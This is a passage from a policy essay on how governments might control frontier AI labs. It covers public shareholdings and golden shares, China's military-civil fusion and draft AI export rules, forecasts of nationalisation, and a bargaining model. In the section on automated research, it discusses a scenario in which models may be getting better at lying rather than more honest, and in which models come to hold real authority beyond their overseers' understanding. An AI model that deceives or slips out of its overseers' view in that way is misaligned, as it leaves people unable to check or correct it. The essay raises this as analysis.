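|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 10% | Yes, if the shares rise or pay dividends | Hardly | Penalty for giving up control of the foundry business |
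| US Steel golden share | No | Vetoes over a fixed list | Must keep its headquarters and production in the country |
| 5% of a lab in a public fund | A little | Hardly, without special rights | Loosely |
| Sanders's 50% | Potentially a great deal | Can block but not command | Very closely |

Sharing the proceeds doesn't require votes, so a fund could take non-voting shares and avoid most of the arguments about control. Congress could instead tax the companies, as Amodei suggests. On the same $20 billion profit, raising the tax rate by five percentage points would bring in $1 billion a year, twice the fund's dividend. Shares have the advantage of being valuable before a company makes any profit. However, if most of the gains from AI go to the companies that use it, a fund that owned only labs would miss them. OpenAI's fund would invest in both kinds of company.

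A golden share is a much better tool for steering a company than an ordinary shareholding. A government could ask for a veto over a merger, a move abroad, a transfer of weights to a foreign data centre or the release of a very capable model. Officials would easily hear about events like these, as they did about Granite City, but they would be far less likely to hear about a change in how the lab trains a model to refuse. They also couldn't use a veto to make a lab build something. Owning 5% of Anthropic would not have helped Hegseth in February, because shareholders don't vote on usage policies. He would have needed a special right to approve the terms offered to government customers.

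Sanders wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no". With half the seats on a company's board, the public's directors could block a large training run by tying the vote, but only if the managers needed the board's approval for it. Otherwise the run would continue, and those directors couldn't halt it by themselves.

Owning shares in a company also gives the state a financial interest in keeping the company's value high. Suppose regulators order a safety measure that cuts the value of the $1 trillion lab by 10%. A fund with a 5% stake loses $5 billion, about $15 a person, and few voters would notice. If a similar order cut the value of Sanders's whole fund by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, about $2,000 a person, and everyone would have come to expect a yearly payment.

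### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that government shareholdings create a conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, argues that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, because it also buys from, taxes, investigates and may prosecute them. The Commerce Department already has several of these roles. It holds the Intel shares and controls chip exports, and in June it ordered two of Anthropic's models off the market. That order would have cost the department money if it had owned 5% of Anthropic. If it had owned 5% of OpenAI instead, people would have asked whether it was helping its own investment.

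The usual answer to this conflict of interest is to give the shares to an independent body. A 2025 House bill to study a federal wealth fund would place the study commission within the Federal Reserve System and have it consult international standards for such funds, according to Rep. McGarvey's office (2025). A fund that could neither vote its shares nor talk to regulators would remove much of the conflict, although elected politicians would still want its payments to rise. Such a fund would also be unable to steer the companies. Under Sanders's proposal, commissioners would vote the shares, so they would need independence from the president who nominated them.

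A lab that had just given the government $50 billion would also be asking it for contracts, permits and export licences, so the gift could easily look like a payment for political favour. US Steel's charter shows how personal such an arrangement can become. Altman's suggestion that every leading company give the same 5% would help, particularly if Congress made it compulsory, because no company could buy favour by giving more.

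Even if the government held the same percentage of each established company, it could still shield them as a group. Cheaper models from a start-up or an open-weight developer would reduce the value of the public's shares, so officials might be slower to approve those models. Sanders's bill would cover a successful newcomer once its AI receipts passed $200 million, but until then the fund would gain if the newcomer failed. The bill also bans bailouts of AI companies, though Congress could repeal the ban to save the fund.

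Critics of the bill also expect companies to move abroad, according to The Center Square. The bill's rules cover companies that leave to avoid the tax, but would do little to stop a founder from starting the next company in another country. Even a small government stake could cause problems with foreign customers. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 sales outside the United States, warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to new restrictions in other countries.

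## China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is, strictly, the exchange of technology and talent between China's civilian economy and its military, mainly through contracts, grants and joint projects. American officials often use the term for all the ways Beijing can direct a private firm, including the golden shares that state bodies hold in several technology companies. The state's strongest powers over an AI company come from laws outside military-civil fusion, such as those on data, content and exports.

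### From Deng to Xi

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the present policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began encouraging China's state-owned arms companies to also make civilian goods, to help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the policy under its current name in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the emphasis has moved to bringing civilian technology, above all AI, into China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

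Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and since 2017 he has chaired a central commission that coordinates it across ministries, provinces and the armed forces. Companies are more likely to deal with two lower-level bodies. The defence-industry regulator supports military research at universities and helps decide who may make weapons. The equipment department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, buys weapons and funds research. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, for reasons that are unclear, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the strategy's goals.

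Chinese leaders keep relaunching military-civil fusion because the PLA is still cut off from the most innovative part of the economy, according to CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai. American politicians have tended to take this high-level attention as proof that fusion works. Chinese experts use the same term for the Pentagon's ties with private industry, which they regard as the most successful example of fusion.

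### Contracts, laboratories and mobilisation

For a company, fusion mostly means a chance to sell to the PLA. Since 2015 the military has put more of its tenders on public websites. A firm that wants to develop or make advanced weapons needs a special certificate, which only about 1,000 private companies held in 2016. As of 2021, firms with foreign investors, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the necessary licences. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the American stock market and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. US rules on facility clearances are more flexible, since a foreign-owned company can do classified work if it accepts American proxy holders.

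Some companies also do research with the arms industry. Baidu set up a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. The laboratory reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek helped run a machine-reading contest for the Central Military Commission's equipment department, which wanted the technology for military intelligence.

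Universities supply much of the talent. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have worked closely with the PLA for decades. According to CNAS, several hundred others receive military funding, teach military students or do defence research. Official plans also call for common technical standards, so that a commercial drone part or data format can go into a military system without a redesign.

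Between 2015 and 2021, the state helped set up more than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion, with a combined target of about $68.5 billion. Some appear to have raised less than they announced, and others may simply pass money back to the state-owned arms industry.

In a war the state could go much further. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the authorities can requisition civilian "facilities, equipment, premises and other materials" once the country's leaders order mobilisation. They must return the property after use and compensate the owner for direct losses. A data centre fits this description. Model weights fit it less well, but a Chinese company would be unwise to assume they are exempt. The US Congress let a comparable power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953.

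### Must companies share their technology?

Mike Pence, as vice president, said that companies in China must share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat", and Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said much the same. Kania and Laskai found no such law. A bill on military-civil fusion has been on the agenda of China's legislature since 2012 but had made little progress by 2020, which suggests officials themselves thought their powers incomplete.

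Chinese law does, however, impose several very general duties. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law does not specify how much help is enough. A Chinese company has no realistic prospect of getting a court to narrow Article 7, whereas Anthropic could ask a judge in the United States what "supply chain risk" means.

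The law is probably broad enough for the state to get user data, or a way into a product, from almost any company in China. It is much less useful for building a weapon, because an intelligence officer can demand a database and check that it has arrived, but a new military AI model needs months of willing work by people who know more about it than the officer does. Kania and Laskai conclude that fusion relies more on incentives than on coercion, and that the state does not really need a law to force a company to hand something over.

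### Other levers

Communist Party rules call for a Party unit in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires the company to support the unit's activities. In a private company the unit normally has no formal vote on products, but officials can use it to reach managers directly. Research cited by CNAS found that even state-owned companies often comply with Party orders only symbolically. Among private companies, compliance depended most on whether the chief executive or board had political connections.

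Special management shares give the state a formal role in a company. Typically, a state-backed fund buys about 1% of an important subsidiary and gets a board seat. In 2021 one such fund took 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for some of its Chinese apps, along with the right to appoint one of three directors. State funds have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. All three companies run large platforms for news, video or social media, and the shares seem to be meant mainly to give the state influence over content. Outsiders know the terms of these shares mostly from press reports, whereas US Steel's charter lists what the American government may veto.

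The state has a more direct say over how a lab trains its chatbots. China has built up rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, with control of information as a central aim (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

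Chinese regulators therefore control what a model is trained to refuse, a power the Pentagon could not get from Anthropic through a contract. But the rules cover services for the public in China, not models that a company uses only internally, and they don't require permission for a training run.

Officials also influence who gets money and computing power. In 2025, several city-owned funds invested in Zhipu, which makes the Z.ai models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a "strategic exoskeleton" in which the state builds large computing platforms, buys services, sets standards and draws companies into national projects while leaving them privately owned. It calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many other tools has little need to nationalise a lab.

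Travel limits are harder to document because officials rarely announce them. China's exit law lets the government stop a citizen from leaving if the trip might harm national security. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid traveling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

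The case of Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore, is better documented. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a review of the deal and, the Financial Times reported, barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. In April 2026, officials ordered the parties to undo the deal. Beijing still had power over the company after its move because the founders were Chinese citizens who could be called back.

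### iFlytek and DeepSeek

iFlytek has long worked with the state. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, owns about a tenth of it, and the government chose it to lead a national platform for speech technology. According to McFaul and colleagues, iFlytek helped develop China's first mass system for recognising and monitoring voices, and played a key role in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. The US government put it on an export blacklist in 2019.

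The military contracts belong to a different company, iFlytek Digital. It won 20 AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, more than any other firm that did not report state ownership. They included one for a system to process and translate speech and one for a system to support decisions. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but its ultimate beneficiaries are iFlytek executives. The contracts and the ties between the two companies are well documented, but the records do not show whether the PLA gets iFlytek's best models, or whether iFlytek sold the subsidiary to protect itself from further sanctions.

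DeepSeek's ties with the military are much less clear. Liang Wenfeng, who runs a hedge fund in Hangzhou, founded the company in 2023 and paid for its early models. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations and that PLA procurement records mentioned it more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the claims, and the official offered no public evidence that the company itself had sold anything to the PLA.

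The PLA uses DeepSeek's models. 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan with clearance for classified projects, has won some of the largest contracts to build them into military systems. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so 100 Trust can download them like anyone else. A tender that specifies DeepSeek therefore shows that the PLA wants the model, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's staff helped or even knew.

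The Cairo Review goes further and finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. That is a fair description of DeepSeek's public record, but it is too generous to iFlytek, given who is behind iFlytek Digital. A secret contract would also leave no public trace.

DeepSeek may also be growing more dependent on outside investors. In October 2026 it reportedly raised $15 billion from the technology group Tencent and the battery maker CATL (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Both are private companies, but large enough that Beijing watches them closely. No special management share in DeepSeek has come to light.

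### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November.

The draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on especially sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Models of any size trained on a less sensitive category, "important data", would need an export licence, as would AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Officials decide what counts as sensitive, so a lab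 that trains on hospital or transport records might not know in advance whether its model would be banned from export or need a licence.

China treats models that need a licence differently depending on how the foreign customer gets them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, published by the state news agency Xinhua, describe the main cases.

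| How a restricted model reaches a foreign customer | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Over the internet, through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on the customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

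Technology that is already public is exempt, so the draft does not try to recall models that foreigners have downloaded.

Howard Lutnick's June order stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 over the internet. The Chinese draft regulates the transfer of models but not their use online. This suits Chinese labs, which can keep their foreign users, and the state, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can still cut a customer off.

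One part of the policy took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, including for exports already under way. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), lists the transfers that count: selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take over the technology's owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases just by notifying a company. The takeover clause would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus if the technology were on the list. Companies must state who the recipient is, what the technology is for and how much they expect to earn, so the ministry will learn a lot about the industry even if it never refuses an export.

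On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, had registered and received the right to publish their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek now apparently needs the ministry's acknowledgement to do what it used to do on its own.

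The companies had some influence on the draft. The ministry says it consulted the main ones beforehand, according to ifeng. The exemptions for online services and published weights are roughly what the companies would have asked for. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing much tighter limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including on foreign access to their most advanced models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Xi praised open source in a July speech but also called for security and "controllability".

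### How far fusion works

The best public evidence comes from what the PLA buys. McFaul and colleagues, at the research centre CSET, used keyword searches and language models to collect 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. The notices list 1,560 winners. The researchers sorted the 338 that won at least two contracts into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that do not report any state ownership.

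| | Known value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but received only about a quarter of the money. So private firms now regularly supply military AI, but mostly through small contracts. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions were eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

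Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, is an exception. It sold the PLA a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan, one of the first complete weapons systems known to have come from outside the state-owned companies. Its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. It still counts as a nontraditional vendor because it does not describe itself as state-owned, so the category includes some firms that received substantial help from the state.

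Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63%. These similar rates are weak evidence of fair competition, because each notice lists only the three best bids. If 20 firms compete for a contract, 17 of the losers do not appear, and if most of those are small private companies, their real success rate is far lower.

CSET's other studies suggest the same thing. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier study of military purchases, concluded that fusion was helping the PLA get commercial technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad. A later study examined the military's requests instead of its purchases. The requests range from drone swarms to deepfake tools and systems that make decisions on their own, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The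 PLA may never get working versions of what it requests.

Kania and Laskai's scepticism rests partly on older Chinese estimates that about 2% of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010. McFaul and colleagues' data do not really contradict these estimates. China has more than 460,000 officially recognised high-tech companies, so even if all 1,560 winners were among them, they would make up only about 0.3%. But the share of companies taking part is a poor measure of military strength, because a few hundred good suppliers may be all the PLA needs.

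Kania (2023) later sounded more worried in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, telling a congressional commission that the policy must be recognised as a "consequential component" of Beijing's effort to overtake the United States and might have most effect in new fields such as AI. This still fits the earlier argument, since the state-owned companies' hold on shipbuilding or missiles matters less in a field where private firms are ahead.

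Procurement notices exclude secret contracts, which probably include the most important ones. They also don't show whether a product worked, whether anyone used it, or whether the supplier was eager or under pressure. When a PLA laboratory downloads a free model and runs it on computers it already owns, there is no contract. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative or that fusion caused the trends they found. The known contracts total $535.5 million over two years, less than the combined $800 million ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Because open-weight models are free, that comparison is a poor guide to how much AI each military uses.

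### When the company and the state disagree

Kania and Laskai show that Chinese companies can resist or delay when a government order hurts their business. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it first stalled and then delivered the data printed on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme.

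Didi's later experience makes the example less encouraging. In June 2021 it listed its shares in New York, reportedly against regulators' wishes. Within days, officials opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange the next year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. A company can evade a request when no senior official cares about it, but the state prevails once its leaders decide the matter is important.

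Officials cannot always dictate a company's technical choices, however. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried but ran into persistent technical problems. Officials had to accept its engineers' word that this wasn't working, and the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

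Suppose a PLA institute asks a lab to build a model for analysing radar signals, but the founder wants to keep his best people on the next commercial release. He can hardly refuse, but he can accept the contract, assign a weaker team and report honest but slow progress. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the institute has formal authority and the founder keeps much of the real authority. Officials could replace him, but the engineers might leave, and The Cairo Review argues that a lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

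In practice, Chinese labs still decide how to design and train their models, whom to hire, what to charge and, for the most part, whether to seek military work. The state decides what the models may tell the Chinese public and whether foreigners may buy the labs, and it is starting to decide how the technology leaves the country.

The largest legal difference between China and the United States is that an American company can openly contest the government's demands after refusing them. Anthropic published its reasons, sued the government and won in one of two courts. A Chinese lab could not expect a fair hearing, and a public refusal would probably make its position worse, so disagreements stay private and outsiders seldom learn how they ended. The two systems are closer in practice, since Lutnick also got most of what he wanted from Anthropic with a letter. On direct military work, the usual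 picture is even reversed, because the leading American labs have openly signed large contracts with the Pentagon, while no one has shown that DeepSeek has any with the PLA.

The licence for DeepSeek's early models prohibited military use "in any way", a limit much like Anthropic's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such ban. There is no sign that officials asked for the change, which also made the model more attractive to businesses. But the PLA, or any other military, can now use R1 for any purpose without asking DeepSeek.

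## How control shifts as AI becomes strategically decisive

AI is strategically decisive when having it, or being denied it, could settle the balance of power between states. Most forecasters who have considered how the American government would act as models approached that point expected it to take much more control of the leading labs. They disagreed about whether it would do so through one large project or bit by bit.

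### What forecasters expected

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. He compared the coming years to early 2020, when American officials played down Covid for weeks and then shut down much of the country. He thought a model that could hack critical systems might prompt a similar turn on AI. He expected the leading labs to then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, though he did not think they would have to become government employees. The labs, the cloud companies and the government might instead form a joint venture, which the Pentagon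 would deal with much as it deals with Boeing.

Later that year a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement on the grounds that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that a single project was unlikely. Officials would fear losing the innovation that competition brings. Several companies with leading labs were each worth over a trillion dollars and had built those labs into the rest of their business. The government could also meet most of its security needs more cheaply with other powers. Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of these powers, each ranging from mild to severe. For example, officials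 might place an adviser in a lab, then demand a joint management committee, then board seats, and finally a say in who runs the company. Under this approach, which Cheng and Katzke called soft nationalisation, officials would use more of these powers as security worries grew and take full ownership only as a last resort.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain. In February 2027 a White House staffer drafts a memo giving the president options up to full nationalisation. His advisers from the tech industry talk him out of nationalisation, and he only adds security requirements to the lab's Pentagon contract. China then steals the lab's best model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the lab's security team. In August officials draw up a plan to take rival companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give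 them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

### What happened

| Forecast | Predicted step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Katzke | Officials see models early | Labs can offer a preview of up to 30 days |
| Cheng and Katzke | Officials approve customers | They vetted the first users of GPT-5.6 |
| Cheng and Katzke | Officials approve large training runs | No such rule |
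| Situational Awareness | Labs merge, between late 2026 and 2028 | No merger |
| *AI 2027* | China starts merging its labs, mid-2026 | The labs are still separate companies |
| *AI 2027* | The Pentagon contracts with the leading lab, late 2026 | It signed with four labs in 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | All staff on the lead lab's models need clearances, by mid-2027 | Not required, though one order briefly shut out Anthropic's foreign staff |

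Soft nationalisation has held up best, partly because almost any new federal measure would fit its list of thirteen groups of powers. Its riskier claim was that officials could get what they wanted without owning the labs, and so far they mostly have. Cheng and Katzke also suggested that the government might ban risky uses of AI such as autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In 2026, however, it was Anthropic that wanted limits on those uses, while the Pentagon wanted them removed.

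Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed. Anthropic's Mythos provided something like his frightening demonstration in April 2026, but officials responded by controlling who could use such models and made no serious move to merge the labs. The loosest form of his forecast, that the national security agencies will get heavily involved, has already come true, but Cheng and Katzke also predicted that.

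In the *AI 2027* scenario, officials take notice when a model can hack almost as well as the best people, which is roughly what happened with Mythos. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts this in early 2027, about a year too late, even though AI had advanced more slowly than in the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario also has very little conflict between the government and the lab, OpenBrain, over what the model may do. OpenBrain keeps officials informed because the executive branch is basically the only body that can stop it.

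In June 2026 The Cairo Review predicted that government control would escalate in stages. Officials would first get to see what labs were doing, then attach conditions to releases, and then draw the labs into classified work and give the government priority access to their capacity. They would consider outright seizure only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The process might speed up if a model crossed a widely recognised danger threshold, officials heard about a training run too late, the military came to depend on the models, or there was a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It also predicted that control would grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Events since then have fit this prediction. The White House has drawn up an unpublished framework and a one-page accord, while Congress has passed no law on releasing models.

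### What pulls control each way

The government has some advantages that no company can match. Only it may lawfully use force, so it could send police to the data centre of a lab that defied a valid order. Officials can cite secret intelligence that a lab cannot check, and fear of China makes Congress and the courts more willing to defer to them. They can also punish a lab without taking it over, as they did with Anthropic in 2026.

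The companies work much faster than government agencies and have the people who understand the models. The government also comes to depend on their products. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA, which is part of the department that blacklisted the company, to help with cyber operations against China. This dependence gives a lab leverage, but it also gives officials a strong reason to prevent the lab from ever using it.

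Staff can also leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines how a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic might escalate. The Pentagon first gets an existing model on its own terms, but within months the model falls behind its competitors. It then gets the latest model, which refuses some military tasks because of its training. After a legal fight, the government forces the lab to retrain it. Retraining takes twice as long as it should because people stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers resign. Investors worry that the state could take what they have paid for, and the lab struggles to pay for the compute it has ordered. The government rescues the lab in return for board seats and more classified work, but both slow it down further, and the government ends up controlling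 a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

Some steps in this argument are weak. A public fight with the government did not scare off Anthropic's investors, who still valued the company at roughly $1 trillion in mid-2026, a few months after the Pentagon blacklisted it. But the government has not yet forced any lab to retrain a model, so the most important step is untested.

### When the models do the research

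The engineer's argument depends on labs needing their researchers, but labs are trying to automate research as fast as they can. jhallard accepts that this could undo the argument. A lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, while one with 15 executives in charge of automated research looks more like a defence contractor, which governments have decades of practice in dealing with. The government might therefore do best to wait, which the essay calls "nationalization by patience". The wait may be short, since Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that models were getting closer to being able to improve themselves without human help.

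Automation would also make compute more important. In *AI 2027*, by September 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any person, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Research speeds up only about 50-fold because there are too few chips to run all the experiments. If that is roughly right, chips and electricity would limit progress far more than talent would. A government can redirect chips and electricity much more easily than it can keep a researcher from resigning.

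The larger change concerns loyalty. In Aghion and Tirole's model, $\alpha$ is the share of what the boss wants that she can expect to get from her subordinate's preferred project. She mostly has to accept the $\alpha$ of her human staff, but whoever controls the training of AI systems that do research can try to raise $\alpha$, either for themselves or for somebody else.

Suppose models do 95% of a lab's research. If a government took over the lab and employed all its remaining staff, but left the training to the old executives, most of the research would come from models trained to favour the executives' plans. A government that employed nobody but set the models' training goals and standing instructions might have far more influence over what the lab produced.

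But this works only if the training works. OpenBrain's researchers can't directly set their models' goals or check them. When one model starts giving fewer false answers, they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check what the model does in one. By September 2027, OpenBrain's staff know about as much about what the models are doing as a board of directors knows about its company. The models could then have most of the real authority while the government and the executives argue over formal authority.

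### An illustrative bargain

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how changes like these could move control without any change in the law. Suppose that cooperation between a state and a company is worth 100 in total. Each side also has a fallback, which is what it would get if they failed to agree. They divide the gain over their fallbacks equally, so each side gets

$$\text{its own fallback} + \frac{100 - \text{the sum of the fallbacks}}{2}.$$

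Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total, and the state and the company split equally whatever it adds beyond their fallbacks. If the state's fallback is 20 and the company's is 40, cooperation adds 40, so the state gets 40 and the company gets 60. If the fallbacks change to 40 and 0, cooperation adds 60, so the state gets 70 and the company gets 30. The state now gets most of the value, even though the total is the same and nobody has carried out a threat.

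A second supplier, a good open-weight model or a government laboratory would improve the state's fallback. Commercial and foreign customers improve the company's fallback, while a blacklisting or an export ban weakens it. Automated research probably improves the state's fallback and weakens the company's, because the state could do more with a copy of the weights and the company could no longer warn that its staff would walk out.

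| Situation | State's fallback | Company's fallback | State gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| The state has alternatives and the company has none | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| The state can ruin the company, at some cost to itself | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| One company is far ahead, and the state has no substitute | 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In the third row, carrying out the threat would leave the state with 10 instead of 20, but being able to make the threat raises the state's share from 40 to 55, provided the company believes it. An official who has declared the model essential to national defence will find it harder to convince the company that he would destroy it.

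Among other simplifications, the example treats the value of cooperation as fixed, although pressure can reduce it. If resentful staff and departing researchers cut the total from 100 to 50, while the state's fallback was 40 and the company's was 0, the state would get 45 and the company 5. The state would take most of the total but be barely better off than at the start, which illustrates jhallard's point.

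Some objections also can't be bargained away. If the fallbacks add up to more than 100, no deal can satisfy both sides, which may have been the case between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February. Other parties matter too. An apparent warning from Amazon, whose cloud runs Anthropic's models, led to the June order against Fable 5, and The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become regulators of a sort. Most importantly, the example counts only what the state and the company get, and a deal could suit the officials and executives who made it very well but be terrible for everyone else.

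### Should the state take over?

Aschenbrenner calls his forecast descriptive, but he also thinks a government project would be the least bad option. He argues that if superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) is at first the most powerful weapon in the world, a private chief executive should not command it, just as one should not command the nuclear arsenal. He says courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while AI labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

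Aschenbrenner also argues that regulation would be too slow. Suppose safety tests give ambiguous results just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He thinks a wartime chain of command would make that decision better than a start-up under commercial pressure.

The history Aschenbrenner cites is not very reassuring about governments. Before the Manhattan Project, American officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi about $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 they spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. The argument about checks and balances has a deeper problem, because an officer's refusal to follow an illegal order only restrains leaders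 who need that officer. Automation could remove that restraint from a government as easily as from a company.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security is dangerous, and that Aschenbrenner fails to consider a pause properly and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. The Cairo Review similarly warns that the United States and China will each see the other's growing control over its labs as preparation for war, and will tighten control over their own labs in response. It welcomes a suggestion from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could include China.

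In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects nearly every form of government control. He uses "soft" nationalisation more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke do, to mean shareholdings and profit-sharing. He mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so they have to be discovered through competition. Some of today's leading labs were unknown a few years ago, and officials choosing which labs to support would probably have missed them.

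Thierer also expects favouritism. The economist Alfred Kahn observed that regulators who are responsible for an industry's performance come to identify the public interest with the existing companies. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the board that set American airline fares and routes, and Kahn concluded that abolishing the board was the only solution. Thierer thinks AI labs would likewise learn to please officials instead of customers. He fears for free speech, since a government that part-owned the labs could pressure them over the answers the public gets from their models. He would prefer broad taxes and general rules.

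The argument about speech is convincing for chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, but has little to do with a classified model for missile defence. Favouritism is an even better argument against soft nationalisation in Cheng and Katzke's sense, because a long list of separate powers gives officials many quiet ways to help one lab and hurt another. Thierer does less to answer Aschenbrenner, because taxes and general rules won't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights. If one company gets far enough ahead to threaten the state, competition gives no reassurance, and leaving the company alone would also be a decision about who holds power.

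### One project or several?

A government that wanted more control would still have to choose whether to merge the labs, but it might not need to buy them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much compute to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The owners would keep their companies, though courts might well object to such a broad use of the Act.

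The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought, a research organisation, considers three effects of merging.

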